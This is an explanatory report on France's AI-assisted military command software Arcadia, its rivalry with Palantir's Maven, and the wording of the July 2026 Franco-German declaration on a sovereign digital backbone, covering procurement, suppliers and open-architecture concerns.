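# Arcadia, France's military command software, and the Franco-German plan for a sovereign digital backbone

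## How armies use software to command, and why France sought its own

Arcadia is an AI-assisted command system that the French armed forces are developing with companies such as Mistral AI, Thales and Airbus. It is meant to help a headquarters collect and interpret information from the battlefield and turn a commander's decisions into orders. French officers present it as an alternative to the Maven Smart System, the command software that NATO bought in 2025 from the American company Palantir. Most public knowledge of Arcadia comes from briefings that French generals gave to reporters, including one reported in Ruitenberg's *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026), an article in the trade publication Defense News.

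### Command, control and the shared picture

Command and control (C2) covers the people, procedures and software by which commanders understand a situation, decide and give orders. The US Department of Defense defines it as a designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces in carrying out a mission. In its *Defense Primer* (2022), the Congressional Research Service divides C2 into five variables and notes that the US Congress has mostly focused on two of them, authority (who commands) and equipment (how they command).

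French doctrine draws much the same line. *L'IA pour les centres de commandements & contrôle* (2026), a Thales white paper on AI for command centres, quotes the 2019 text, which defines command as the responsibility of a soldier with the authority to assess a situation, plan, give orders and evaluate the results. Control is the part of command that consists of directing the execution and evaluating how it went, not operating machines remotely. Thales lists the networks, procedures and technical equipment separately, as "C2 systems". New software changes what a general sees and how soon, but not the general's authority.

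The software also has to fit the way a staff works. Thales says such systems support set methods, including MEDOT, the French Army's method for working out tactical orders, and the COPD, NATO's planning process.

The common operational picture is central to any headquarters. It is a single shared, updated display of where friendly and enemy forces are and what they are doing, and it used to be a paper map with pins. Definitions differ on whether all users should see the same display. The Estonian dictionary portal Sõnaveeb, under *COP*, gives two English definitions from a military terminology database, one describing a picture "tailored to the user's requirements" and the other "a single identical display". An artillery officer wants ranges and ammunition stocks, a supply officer wants roads and fuel, and both need to see the same enemy positions. Unlike a wall map, software can give each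 of them a different view of the same data.

Armies used command software before they used AI. According to ASDNews' *NATO Relies on Thales for a Real-time View of the Operational Situation* (2021), NATO chose Thales in 2012 to supply its common operational picture software, has used it at its command centres since 2015, and ordered an upgrade in March 2021. NATO commanders were therefore using a French company's command software ten years before the alliance bought Palantir's.

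A shared picture depends on data integration, which means bringing together data from different sources and formats so that people and programs can search, compare and combine it. Much of the difficulty lies in this step. The American armed services each built their own tactical networks, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Army networks could not interface with those of the Navy or the Air Force. In 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined how AI could help with two military tasks, resupplying artillery with ammunition and planning daily air sorties. They concluded that the main obstacle was getting access to the data, and that writing the software was a lesser problem. Much of the data the tools would need was held by individual units, in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets of their own design. Two American case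 studies cannot show that every army has this problem, but nothing about it is specific to the United States.

The last term is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots. It is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. With further training, it can summarise reports, translate, answer questions and draft documents. It can also write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so somebody has to check its work against the sources. The French Army has its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier. A different kind of program, an image-recognition model trained on labelled pictures, is usually used to pick out tanks in drone footage. Both count as AI, and announcements about military AI tend not to distinguish between them.

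### One sighting, from camera to order

In a hypothetical case, a division is defending a river. At 06:10 one of its drones films vehicles on a road that leads to a bridge. An image-recognition model draws boxes around 14 vehicles and gives each a label and a confidence score. The model is useful mainly because it spares people from watching hours of empty road, but it can mistake a farm lorry for an armoured carrier or miss a vehicle under a net.

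At 06:12 a ground radar detects a group of objects moving along the same road, 800 metres nearer the bridge. They could be the column from the film or a second one. The radar measures their speed at 24 kilometres an hour, or 400 metres a minute. At that speed, the filmed column would have covered 800 metres in two minutes. The positions match, so the software merges the two sightings into one track.

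The third piece of evidence is a radio transmission that an antenna intercepted at 06:05. It was of a type that enemy armoured units use, and it came from somewhere inside a circle three kilometres wide. Five minutes before the drone filmed it, the column would have been two kilometres further back, on a stretch of road inside that circle, so it could have sent the transmission. But another transmitter in the circle could also have sent it, so good software would attach this signal to the track with less confidence than it would the radar contact.

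The calculation is simple, but it is hard to get a drone, a radar and an antenna from three manufacturers to express time and position in the same way and send them to the same computer. If the radar's clock is one minute off, the predicted position moves by 400 metres, and the display may show two columns where there is one. The division might then send its reserve to meet a force that does not exist. AI can help match the reports, especially when there are hundreds of tracks, but it cannot make up for data that never arrived.

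An analyst then looks at the film. She counts 11 armoured vehicles and three fuel lorries, checks that no friendly unit or civilian traffic is on that stretch, and confirms the sighting. Software can help by fetching earlier footage of the same road. Her confirmation is useful only if she has the original film and enough time to disagree with the software's output. Once she confirms the sighting, the column appears on everyone's operational picture.

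Staff officers then draft options. The artillery could fire on the column before it reaches the bridge. Engineers could blow up the bridge, if the division won't need it next week. Or an anti-tank company could move up and wait on the near bank. Each option depends on data such as shells in stock, travel times and the position of friendly troops. A language model can collect these figures from reports and write a first draft, and other programs can calculate the travel times. Major Jeffrey Wilson, an analyst with the US Army's V Corps, which has been working with Maven, said in DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* that such tools need defined inputs, instructions and supporting data that reflect how the unit really operates. Without these, he said, the tools risk producing results that are "inconsistent or not actionable".

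The commander chooses the anti-tank company. This is the only step that belongs to the commander alone, but the software has already influenced it, since a commander who reads three options may never think of a fourth. A language model can write the decision up as a standard order and translate it for an allied battalion, and an officer checks the text before it goes out. The drone then flies back to check whether the column has stopped. This check is the "control" in command and control, and it starts the cycle again.

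The best-known figures on how much software can help armies command come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. CSET's 2024 study *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the corps developed the Maven Smart System with technology companies through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Without Maven, soldiers collected and processed the data, sought permission to fire and matched munitions to targets by hand, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour*, which drew on the same study. With Maven, according to CSET, a team of 20 did what had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. This comparison comes from a demonstration, and it measures how many people the process needs, not how often it picks the right target.

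Army Times also quoted the corps's ultimate goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person taking them in turn would have 3.6 seconds for each, enough to approve a decision but hardly enough to examine it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, but the pace at which a headquarters chooses to work matters as much as that rule.

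### Sensor, application and data layer

The drone, radar, antenna and guns in this example are sensor and weapon systems, which observe the world or act on it. The analyst confirms the sighting, the staff compare options and the commander reads them on the screens of a command application. The data layer beneath it consists of the storage, links, common formats and access rules that carry a radar contact to a screen and determine who may see it. "Digital backbone" is a common name for this shared layer and the security and AI services that run on it.

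An army can change its drone supplier much more easily than the supplier of its data layer. It can switch to another maker's drone and keep the same application, provided that the data layer accepts the new drone's data format. If it replaces the data layer, it may have to reconnect every sensor and application.

The data layer is also an obvious target. The Congressional Research Service describes Chinese and Russian strategies that aim to paralyse an opponent's command systems, and reports that some analysts doubt any network can reliably link sensors to weapons under fire and electronic jamming.

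The name "Maven" blurs these distinctions because it may refer to either of two things. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI close to the sensor, to detect and track objects in drone and surveillance data. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of it, is a command application that runs on a large data platform. Descriptions of Arcadia also vary. Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*, an article for the French technology site Numerama, calls it command software, while the financial site Boursorama, in *IA de défense* (2026), calls it a digital ecosystem, which suggests something broader. Neither Arcadia nor Maven is a weapon, but both can help people aim weapons.

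### From NATO's purchase to the July declaration

The sequence of events is short.

- On 25 March 2025 NATO's Communications and Information Agency completed the purchase of its own version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, the part of the alliance that runs its military operations. The agency's announcement, NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), put the time from stating the requirement to buying the system at six months, among the fastest procurements in NATO's history. That August the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre (2025) in Norway, which directs NATO exercises, hosted training on what it called NATO's first AI-enabled system of the kind.
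- In April 2026 General Benoît Desmeulles, commander of the French 1st Army Corps, told reporters that the armed forces were working on a sovereign system that would "essentially be the equivalent of Maven". Ruitenberg, who reported the briefing, wrote that it could be available within a few months, and for exercises in September 2027. The general declined to give specifics.
- On 4 June 2026 General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, publicly named the system as Arcadia and called it "our response to Maven". By then, Ruitenberg reported, the army had already tried it in exercises in Romania and France.
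- On 17 July 2026 the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) agreed to examine a "European sovereign digital backbone" and gave Arcadia as an example of a French contribution.

The French armed forces showed Arcadia to the press on 29 September 2026. They do not expect to bring it into service before the end of 2027, according to Lausson, so France is comparing a system still in development with one that NATO already uses.

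French officers object to relying on Maven partly because of who would control the data. The chief of the defence staff said in October 2026 that mastering data would be central to sovereignty and that France could not leave this to China or the United States, Boursorama reported. Officers also doubt that Maven connects properly with allied systems. Justel said it had not integrated the requirements of Federated Mission Networking, NATO's framework of standards for linking national command systems in joint operations.

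Palantir disputes the technical objection. It told Ruitenberg that Maven complies with the framework's principles and that the company is working with NATO towards official certification. Certification could settle the technical objection but not the first objection, because Maven would still be an American company's product.

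## What the declaration of July 2026 says about Arcadia

France and Germany addressed who controls military data in one sentence of their declaration of 17 July 2026, point (h), the last in a list of defence projects. The Franco-German Defence and Security Council agreed the list at Nörvenich, a German air base near Cologne. The French president, the German chancellor and their foreign and defence ministers took part in the meeting.

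To foster "data sovereignty", the two countries will "examine the development of a European sovereign digital backbone", "taking into consideration" what each can offer in security, AI and cloud computing. The sentence names Arcadia as an example, alongside "comparable German solutions". The declaration doesn't mention Arcadia anywhere else, so any account of what Germany agreed to about it has to rest on these few words.

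The two governments badly needed things to agree on that day. Weeks earlier they had given up on the joint fighter jet central to the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), and Aviation Week's *German Chancellor Teases Defense Ties With France After FCAS Split* (2026) quoted Chancellor Friedrich Merz promising a "comprehensive and modern road map" for defence-industrial cooperation in July. Arcadia does not seem to have been a prominent part of it. The French presidency announced the topics beforehand as nuclear deterrence, missile defence, long-range strike and space, according to Reuters' *Franco-German defence cooperation under strain as Macron, Merz meet* (2026). The Ministère des Armées' communiqué on the defence ministers' preparatory meeting, *Entretien de la ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026), mentions only joint capability programmes in general.

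### The wording, term by term

The two countries promise only to "examine" the backbone, so they could decide against it without breaking that promise. They make stronger commitments elsewhere in the same list.

| Point | Subject | English verbs | German verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Combat standard for air systems | define, develop | definieren, entwickeln |
| (b) | KNDS, the Franco-German tank maker | reaffirm their full commitment | Bekenntnis erneuern |
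| (c) | Research for future tanks | investigate, bring to a proof of concept | prüfen, zur Proof-of-Concept-Reife führen |
| (d) | Long-range missiles | assess, examine | prüfen |
| (e) | Ballistic missile defence | explore | sondieren |
| (f) | Space | explore, continue, intensify, scrutinize | prüfen, fortsetzen, vertiefen, ausloten |
| (g) | JEWEL, a missile early-warning project | continue the implementation | Umsetzung fortsetzen |
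| (h) | Digital backbone | examine | prüfen |

The German text, the Franco-German Defence and Security Council's *Schlussfolgerungen des Deutsch-Französischen Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrats* (2026), is labelled a "courtesy translation". The translator used *prüfen*, to examine or check, for "examine", "assess" and "investigate", and once for "explore", so the differences between these English words probably mean little. Both languages do keep these verbs distinct from "define" and "continue the implementation". The two countries will look into the idea of a backbone, as they will with the long-range missiles. The tank research also begins with "investigate", but it is meant to end in a proof of concept, while the backbone has no stated end point.

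The phrase "taking into consideration" requires France and Germany to consider each other's products in their studies, but neither government has to choose any product it considers. The phrase doesn't exclude components from third countries, although the word "sovereign" would make an American one hard to defend.

The "e.g." makes Arcadia an example of what the two countries will look at. It is the only product the sentence names, which is of some use to France because an officer presenting the system to an ally can now point to a document that the German chancellor endorsed. But the two countries' obligations would be the same without the example.

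The words "as well as comparable German solutions" put German products on an equal footing with Arcadia without naming one. "Comparable" might mean a complete command system like Arcadia or separate pieces of security, AI or cloud software. Readers could not tell from the sentence whether Berlin had a rival product in mind or was leaving room for one. By September, German officials feared that Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one, according to internal notes described in *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*, an article on the technology site The Next Web. The article called the July wording "diplomacy rather than a decision", which is a fair reading.

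The declaration describes the backbone as "European", but only France and Germany have agreed to examine it. They gave no third country, EU body or NATO command a part in it, although they listed British partners for the long-range missiles and agreed to open JEWEL to others.

### What a "digital backbone" could be

The governments did not define "digital backbone", but the three elements listed in point (h) fit its common meaning, the shared data layer beneath command applications. They are data-centric security, which attaches protection to each piece of data; artificial intelligence; and cloud computing, in which many users draw on shared servers over a network. The list does not include a headquarters display.

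The closest thing to an official explanation is a German defence ministry press release of the same day, *Deutsch-Französischer Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrat stärkt strategische Zusammenarbeit von Deutschland und Frankreich* (BMVg, 2026). According to the ministry, the two countries are examining an AI-supported European data-analysis platform that would fuse information from systems such as drones, satellites and radars. The ministry did not use the word "backbone" or mention Arcadia, but no other item in the Council's list matches the description. In September, TNW went further and described a backbone that would combine such data into one operational picture for commanders.

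These descriptions differ in how much the two armies would share. In the example of the enemy column approaching the river, a German division might hold the bank beside a French division.

- With a shared data layer only, a German radar contact would reach the French headquarters in a form its software could read. Each army would keep its own command application.
- With a shared analysis platform, both would also rely on the same program to decide whether the radar contact and the drone film show one column or two. If the program got it wrong, both headquarters could receive the same error.
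- With a shared operational picture, the two staffs would work from the same application, or something close to it. Germany would then be near to adopting Arcadia or an equivalent outright.

The wording therefore allows Germany to support a common backbone in the narrow sense and still refuse Arcadia as its command system. Arcadia is a slightly odd example, since French officers present it as a command system and the sentence is about the layer underneath. The drafters may have been thinking of Arcadia's own data layer, or they may not have decided what they wanted to build.

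The declaration does not define "sovereign" either. The two governments had published a joint definition of digital sovereignty a month earlier in BMDS's *Franco-German Joint paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), hosted by the German digital ministry. But that paper opens with a disclaimer that sets aside defence and national security as matters needing their own framework.

### What the governments left out

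The two countries set no budget or deadline for examining the backbone. They appointed no body to lead the work, chose no supplier and gave no criteria for comparing French and German products. They did not mention Palantir or Maven. The closest they came was a general promise, earlier in the declaration, to reduce "our strategic dependencies".

None of the eight points has a budget or a deadline, so their absence from point (h) is no sign of special reluctance about the backbone. The lack of a lead body is a bigger problem because the project is so loosely defined. The company KNDS and the initiative JEWEL already exist, so people are working on both. With nobody in charge and no due date, the study of the backbone can lapse without anyone cancelling it.

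The declaration's political weight is also limited. In *Franco-German deterrence exercises and defence cooperation planning*, the Warsaw think tank OSW judged that a future French president could withdraw from most of its commitments. France elects a president in 2027, and OSW notes that the nationalist National Rally opposes joint defence initiatives. OSW assessed the declaration as a whole and did not discuss the point on the backbone, which commits the two countries to less than most of the other points do.

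The other documents from that day do not supply the missing details. After the meeting at Nörvenich, the two cabinets met in nearby Brühl, where the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) adopted a separate and much longer text. In its section on digital sovereignty, AI and data centres, the governments promise to "significantly reduce dependencies on non-European tech suppliers", but the section concerns civil technology and does not mention Arcadia. The word "backbone" appears once in the text, where IRIS², the EU's planned satellite communications network, is described as the "data backbone" of a European space system.

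Merz and President Emmanuel Macron then spoke to the press. The German Federal Government's *Working together to build a secure Europe* (2026) summarises the press conference and lists air defence, stand-off weapons, KNDS, a nuclear exercise and support for Ukraine as the defence points. A Reuters report of the same event, published by the Miami Herald as *France, Germany expand defence partnership as Europe seeks more military autonomy* (2026), gives more space to China and the French nuclear deterrent. Neither account mentions the backbone or Arcadia. Both are condensed, so one of the leaders may have mentioned them, but the German government did not count either among the day's most important results.

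### A separate standard for fighters and drones

Point (a) is easy to confuse with the backbone because it also concerns military data, sovereignty and links between systems. In it, France and Germany promise to define a "European collaborative combat standard" so that fighters and their accompanying drones can work together, whichever European country built them. They also promise to develop a secure framework for sharing information, with an open, modular architecture and shared interfaces.

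The standard is what remains of the most ambitious part of FCAS. The programme was meant to link a new fighter, drones and other systems through a "combat cloud", a network for exchanging data in flight. Il Foglio's *Macron and Merz are giving it another go* (2026) describes the standard as an attempt to save that digital component after the fighter project failed. The Miami Herald reported that Macron said at the press conference that manufacturers were still making progress on the cloud. Companies are therefore already working on related technology, which may be why the governments felt able to write "define" and "develop".

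The two projects differ in practice mainly in who uses the data. A fighter pilot who passes a target to an accompanying drone needs the two aircraft to exchange usable data within seconds. A corps headquarters collects reports from many sources, often over hours, and uses them to plan. Another difference is that a standard is a set of rules that several products can follow, whereas the German ministry describes the other project as a platform that somebody would have to build and run.

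The two projects could eventually be linked. BMVg lists command facilities among the things that combat clouds should connect, so a drone's radar contact might one day pass through the air network into the backbone and on to a command post. But the governments did not link the projects, and progress on the air standard would not by itself show that Arcadia was advancing.

### How the press reported it

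Reporters turned the sentence into a much bigger promise. In the headline of TNW's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*, the two countries pledge to build a competitor to Palantir's military software, and the article describes Arcadia as "named as the starting point". Politico's headline, preserved in the news tracker PULSE's *France, Germany vow to develop Palantir rival* (2026), used the verb "vow".

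The declaration puts a sovereign European system on France and Germany's joint agenda and names Arcadia as an example, but it does not commit them to build anything or to start from Arcadia. A study of the backbone could begin with a German product, or from scratch, and still follow the agreement. TNW wrote that the two countries had pledged to develop an alternative, but a few words later, in its second sentence, it correctly used the verb "examine". Politico's article was evidently more careful than its headline, since InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Франція та Німеччина хочуть створити європейську альтернативу Palantir* (2026), says that the two countries promise to consider developing an alternative and give Arcadia as an example.

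Palantir appears in these stories because of events around the declaration. French generals had been calling Arcadia their response to Maven since the spring. In June, France's domestic intelligence service announced that it would replace Palantir with software from the French company ChapsVision, and TNW reported that its German counterpart had also chosen ChapsVision. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, had said that the alliance had no real alternative to Palantir's military AI. These events made it reasonable to read the backbone as aimed at Palantir, but that is still an inference about motive, and France and Germany had agreed only to examine the backbone, not to build it.

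The search for a replacement continued after July. Four months later, Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026) reported in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* that European defence ministries were still looking for ways to limit their dependence on Palantir.

### The new armaments dialogue

If point (h) becomes a project, it will probably do so through a regular dialogue that the Council set up in the paragraph after the list. The German state secretary for armament and innovation and the *délégué général pour l'armement*, the head of France's defence procurement agency, are to hold the dialogue, with the two countries taking turns as host. It will cover all relevant questions of joint armament and defence innovation and take place within the existing Franco-German Armament and Innovation Committee.

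The two officials are senior enough to agree on a definition of the backbone, appoint a team, ask Berlin which German products it wants considered and set a date for a decision, none of which the declaration did. The forum also suits the lesson Macron drew from FCAS, where the industrial partners Dassault and Airbus fell out. He said that France and Germany would tighten the governance and supervision of future joint projects, the Miami Herald reported.

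But the Council did not instruct the dialogue to take up the backbone, and it gave the two officials no budget or new powers. They will also have tanks, missiles, satellites and the air combat standard to discuss. The Council did not fix how often they meet. The declaration describes the meetings only as "regular", while OSW describes them as annual. At one meeting a year, the two officials would have one or two chances to discuss the backbone before the end of 2027, the earliest the French armed forces expect to bring Arcadia into service.

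## What Arcadia is, who runs it and who supplies it

At the end of 2026, Arcadia is a working prototype with a procurement programme forming around it. Neither Germany nor the French Army can buy it yet as a finished product. French units have run versions of it in exercises, but companies were still competing for the contracts in October, and the armed forces do not expect to bring it into service before the end of 2027.

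### From Artemis to the press presentation

Arcadia builds on Artemis, an older project of the French armed forces ministry for processing very large amounts of data. On 24 June 2022 the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the defence procurement agency, gave ATHEA, a joint venture of Thales and the IT company Atos, the first order to build a platform called ARTEMIS.IA. The DGA's *Le ministère des Armées lance la réalisation du projet ARTEMIS.IA* (2022) describes the aim as a sovereign and secure way for the ministry to process data on a massive scale and apply AI to it, which places Artemis mainly in the data layer.

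The only evidence linking Arcadia to Artemis is one sentence in the Defense News report on General Justel's June briefing, which describes Arcadia as building on "previous work" under Artemis. UNDEF, an Argentine defence university, reposted the report as *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*. The sentence could mean that Arcadia's developers reuse Artemis software, or only that the ministry learned from Artemis what it wanted next. If they reuse the software, a company that Thales partly owns has already built some of what Arcadia runs on, and Thales's rivals start at a disadvantage.

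General Desmeulles did not use the name Arcadia at his briefing in April 2026, but he stressed the same distributed design that Justel later described. Ruitenberg (2026) reports in *France readies AI powered combat data management similar to US Maven* that the general also said his corps was getting "very, very good" results. He was referring to the corps's data-centred way of working, not to a test of Arcadia, and he thought that way of working still had a little way to go.

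On 2 June Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, opened the Senate's debate on an update to the military spending plan. She called reducing France's dependencies a major aim of the update and spoke of replacing American equipment with European or even French equipment, according to the Senate's summary record, *Programmation militaire pour les années 2024 à 2030* (2026). Arcadia is supposed to serve this policy. In her opening speech she covered munitions, drones, satellites and long-range strike, but did not mention Arcadia or any other command software. Justel named the system in public two days later.

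The press presentation followed on 29 September and included the cautious date for entry into service that Lausson reported. That date is compatible with Desmeulles's hope of having the system for exercises in September 2027, because an army can use software in an exercise before formally accepting it. If the exercises exposed a serious fault, though, the developers would have only about three months to fix it before the earliest date for entry into service.

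### The public bodies

Justel said that the Army, the joint staff and the CND, the ministry's digital body, had been working on alternatives to Maven. He did not say which of them was in charge.

The Army staff, which prepares the Army's future equipment and organisation, has been the most visible of the three. Both generals who described the system in the spring are Army officers. According to UNDEF, the Army has been developing use cases for Arcadia (specific jobs the software should do for a headquarters), both alone and with the companies. It is also buying more data hubs, the servers that Arcadia's command posts would use in the field.

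The joint staff works for the chief of the defence staff and covers the Army, the Navy and the Air and Space Force. Its involvement suggests France wants a system for all three. The Paris news site La Lettre has called Arcadia the future command platform of the "état-major", or staff. But most of the public evidence so far comes from the Army, and a system that suits an army corps would need more work before commanders could use it to run an air campaign.

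According to La Lettre's *Les entreprises du Cercle de l'arbalète se positionnent sur les marchés* (2026), the CND (Commissariat au numérique de défense) spends about €1.3 billion a year on purchases, and an association of special-forces suppliers set up a group in January to help start-ups and large companies win CND contracts. An earlier digital body, the Agence du numérique de défense, ran Artemis, which is a precedent for a digital office managing this kind of project while the DGA places the order.

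AMIAD, the ministry's agency for defence AI, was created on 1 May 2024, according to the chairman of the Assemblée nationale's defence committee at a hearing with the agency's director, Bertrand Rondepierre. Justel did not include AMIAD among the bodies working on alternatives to Maven, which is odd because AI is Arcadia's selling point. But AMIAD does seem to have some connection to Arcadia. Thierry (2026) introduced Arcadia as one of the armed forces' main AI projects in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, an October interview with Alain Droniou, the agency's technical deputy director.

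AMIAD also gained influence over purchasing in June, when Vautrin declared defence AI an "essential security interest", which allows the ministry to use exceptional purchasing procedures under EU law. In the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), she said this would let in new companies faster and, where necessary, cut delays from months to weeks. AMIAD is responsible for carrying out the decision.

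It is not certain that the decision covers Arcadia. The ministry defined defence AI as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force. A headquarters program that proposes targets is much closer to that definition than one that summarises reports. Vautrin mentioned the conduct of operations among the activities that would benefit, so the ministry probably means to include command software.

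The DGA's role in Arcadia is the least clear. It normally runs France's large armament programmes, and Vautrin told the Senate that its orders, excluding the nuclear deterrent, had risen from €14 billion in 2024 to €31 billion in 2026. Its head will also represent France in the new armaments dialogue with Germany, and so could be negotiating about Arcadia while having little control over it.

### The named companies

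Justel listed Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus among the companies developing Arcadia with the armed forces. He did not say which company was making which part, but their other products allow some reasonable guesses.

Mistral develops large language models. It has a framework agreement with the ministry, which sets terms in advance so that the ministry can place orders later without negotiating from scratch. The agreement doesn't by itself give Mistral a place in any particular system. Thierry reports that the ministry uses the partnership for drafting armament contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a robotic unit, but does not list Arcadia among these uses. Mistral might supply the language model that reads and drafts documents in Arcadia, but the Army also has its own model, Berthier, and Justel did not explain how the two would share the work.

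Safran.AI is the AI business of the aerospace group Safran. It grew out of Preligens, a start-up that made software for analysing satellite images, so it could plausibly supply the image recognition, such as the program that draws boxes around vehicles in drone film.

Thales has the widest range of relevant products. Besides its share in ATHEA, it makes ANTICIPE, an AI assistant for command posts. Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire*, an article on a report by the French land-defence industry association GICAT, cites ANTICIPE and ARTEMIS.IA as examples of what AI can do in a headquarters. It lists the goals as shortening the decision cycle from 24 hours to a few minutes, processing a hundred times more information with the same number of staff, and cutting operators' training time by 30%. These figures are goals announced by the industry that sells the tools, not results.

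Airbus's Multi-Domain Combat Cloud would be an obvious basis for connecting air and land forces, but less is known about Airbus's role in Arcadia than about any other company's. In October, La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026) described the programme as carried "notably" by Mistral, Thales and Safran. The word "notably" suggests the list may be incomplete, so Airbus could be involved, but the article would probably have named one of Europe's largest defence companies if it had a leading part.

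All four have French roots or large French operations, and German officials have complained about this. Other French companies could still join. Ruitenberg's April article mentioned Comand AI and ChapsVision among France's defence AI companies, but only as background, not as suppliers to Arcadia.

### HexaForce and the contest for the contracts

Arcadia is easy to confuse with HexaForce, Thales's own command system. In mid-September 2026, about two weeks before the press saw Arcadia, Thales announced that HexaForce was available.

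In *Thales in ‘quite advanced’ talks with NATO countries on AI-powered command software* (Ruitenberg, 2026), Patrick Moreau, Thales's vice president for multi-domain operations, described HexaForce as an "overlay" on an army's existing command systems. It serves headquarters from army corps down to battalion and does not replace the tactical systems that supply sensor data. HexaForce takes in data from existing systems and proposes courses of action, including firing options for air or land forces. An operator chooses the mission, which the software then sends down to the tactical level, and Moreau said there was "no automated action".

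Thales and its users set a goal of planning 1,000 target missions a day, ten times as many as before. That is one every 86 seconds around the clock, much slower than the 1,000 decisions an hour the American 18th Airborne Corps aimed for.

As described, HexaForce is very similar to Arcadia. Thales developed it with input from the French Army and designed it around the same NATO standards, and it runs across data hubs in a mesh network. It also took part in the same NATO interoperability exercise in Poland in June. HexaForce may be Arcadia under its commercial name.

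The evidence suggests that Thales's HexaForce is not Arcadia under another name. Moreau said that HexaForce was ready, while Arcadia is at least a year from service. He repeatedly called HexaForce a NATO solution and not a French one, and said that talks with several NATO countries were "quite advanced". Arcadia also involves Mistral, Safran.AI and Airbus, and Airbus sells a competing product. It is more likely that Thales built its own product from what it learned with the French Army and would like the ministry to put it at the centre of Arcadia. If the ministry refuses, Thales can still sell it elsewhere.

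Thales's marketing makes the distinction harder to see. The press release *Thales Unveils HexaForce* (2026) describes an open architecture "co-designed with armed forces". On its product page, Thales claims more than 20 years of operational experience with the French forces and NATO. Thales announced HexaForce only in September, so that must refer mostly to earlier software. In an announcement about a command academy run with the training company DCI, Thales wrote that HexaForce meets the French forces' requirements in all domains. That is the supplier's assessment, and the same statement from the customer would be stronger evidence.

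The ministry seems to want competition. In La Lettre's *Thales* (6 October 2026), Matthieu Fauroux reported that Thales was positioning itself "noisily" for the Arcadia contracts but would face lively competition from Systematic and ChapsVision because the armed forces wanted to open up the programme. Thales is thus both a development partner and a bidder, and its work on the prototype does not guarantee it the main contracts.

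Of the two rivals, the Danish company Systematic competes directly with HexaForce through SitaWare, an established command system. ChapsVision's background is in data analysis. According to ChapsVision (2026), its Argonos platform won a place in OTDH, the French domestic intelligence service's project for processing large volumes of mixed data, after a competition in two lots with several bidders. AFP's *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu, announcing the service's break with Palantir, said France could not accept "new strategic dependencies in the digital sphere". ChapsVision has won a sensitive French contract, but intelligence analysts searching records in an office have different needs from a corps staff that may lose its connection during a battle.

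The ministry could also split the work, as the intelligence service did. ChapsVision might handle data analysis while Systematic or Thales supplied the command application. Choosing Systematic, a Danish company, would help answer the political criticism that Arcadia is too French. But French officers who call Arcadia a sovereign system would have to accept that a company in another European country maintained part of it.

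### Open architecture and the problem of lock-in

An open architecture uses shared interfaces so that components from different suppliers can be added or replaced. It is meant to prevent vendor lock-in, where a buyer cannot change supplier without unacceptable cost or loss of data. Justel said the French forces used to give a manufacturer the system, and everything then went through that company. "Everything is closed, they own all the data," he said. He wants Arcadia to be a system where "any manufacturer can plug in" and nobody has exclusive ownership of data.

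Pascal Allizard, a senator from the Republicans, also supported the idea in the Senate debate. He argued that technology was changing so fast that military programmes needed lighter technical requirements and more open architectures, so that the forces could add to a system during its life. Almost every supplier now promises openness, including Thales for HexaForce, but the promise means little until the buyer knows who controls the parts that everything else connects to.

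In the river example, one program merged the drone film and the radar contact into a single track. Suppose a start-up offers a better program in 2030, and the Army wants to replace the old supplier's version.

The start-up first needs the interface specification, which describes exactly how the program receives sightings and passes on tracks. If the state owns the specification, it can give it to any bidder, but if the old supplier owns it, that company can charge for access or change the interface in an update and leave its competitor's program unable to connect. NATO's standards help because no company owns them. However, they are mainly meant to link one nation's system with another's, and they would not define every connection between the programs inside Arcadia.

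If the Army changed supplier, it would want to keep the old tracks, the analysts' corrections and the security labels attached to them. It might legally own all of this data but be unable to use it, if only the old supplier's program could read the files. So Justel needs to promise not only ownership but also that the Army can export its data at any time, in a documented format and with the labels intact. His statement that "all data can be shared by everyone" also cannot be meant literally, because a headquarters has to restrict some intelligence even among its own officers, let alone among competing companies.

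Integration is the hardest work to keep open. Somebody must test the start-up's program with all the others, find out why a track disappears when two updates clash, and take responsibility for the result. After a few years, the people who do this know things about the system that are not written down anywhere. If Thales did the integration and also sold HexaForce as a component, it would be judging its rivals' products. The ministry could avoid this by keeping the integration in-house, perhaps at the CND or AMIAD, or by hiring a company that is barred from supplying anything else. Either option would need skilled engineers for many years, which is the expensive part of keeping the system open.

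Justel did not say who would own the interfaces or do the integration. Until the ministry specifies this, his promise is a statement of intent, though a sensible one that the ministry, as the customer, has an interest in keeping. The ministry could probably replace a supplier of language models without much trouble, since even HexaForce lets users choose their own models. But Thales still owns HexaForce's central software, and the equivalent software in Arcadia would be much harder to replace.

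It is unclear whether "any manufacturer" includes Palantir, which told Defense News that it "welcomes the opportunity to integrate with Arcadia". A purely technical definition of openness would allow the company in, and a French headquarters may well need to exchange data with Maven, the Palantir system used by NATO. But running a Palantir component inside Arcadia, unlike exchanging data with Maven, would defeat the purpose of the project. France will need a rule about who may connect and to what. The ministry offered a starting point in its June announcement on defence AI, when it spoke of controlling "the dependencies to which it consents" rather than having none.

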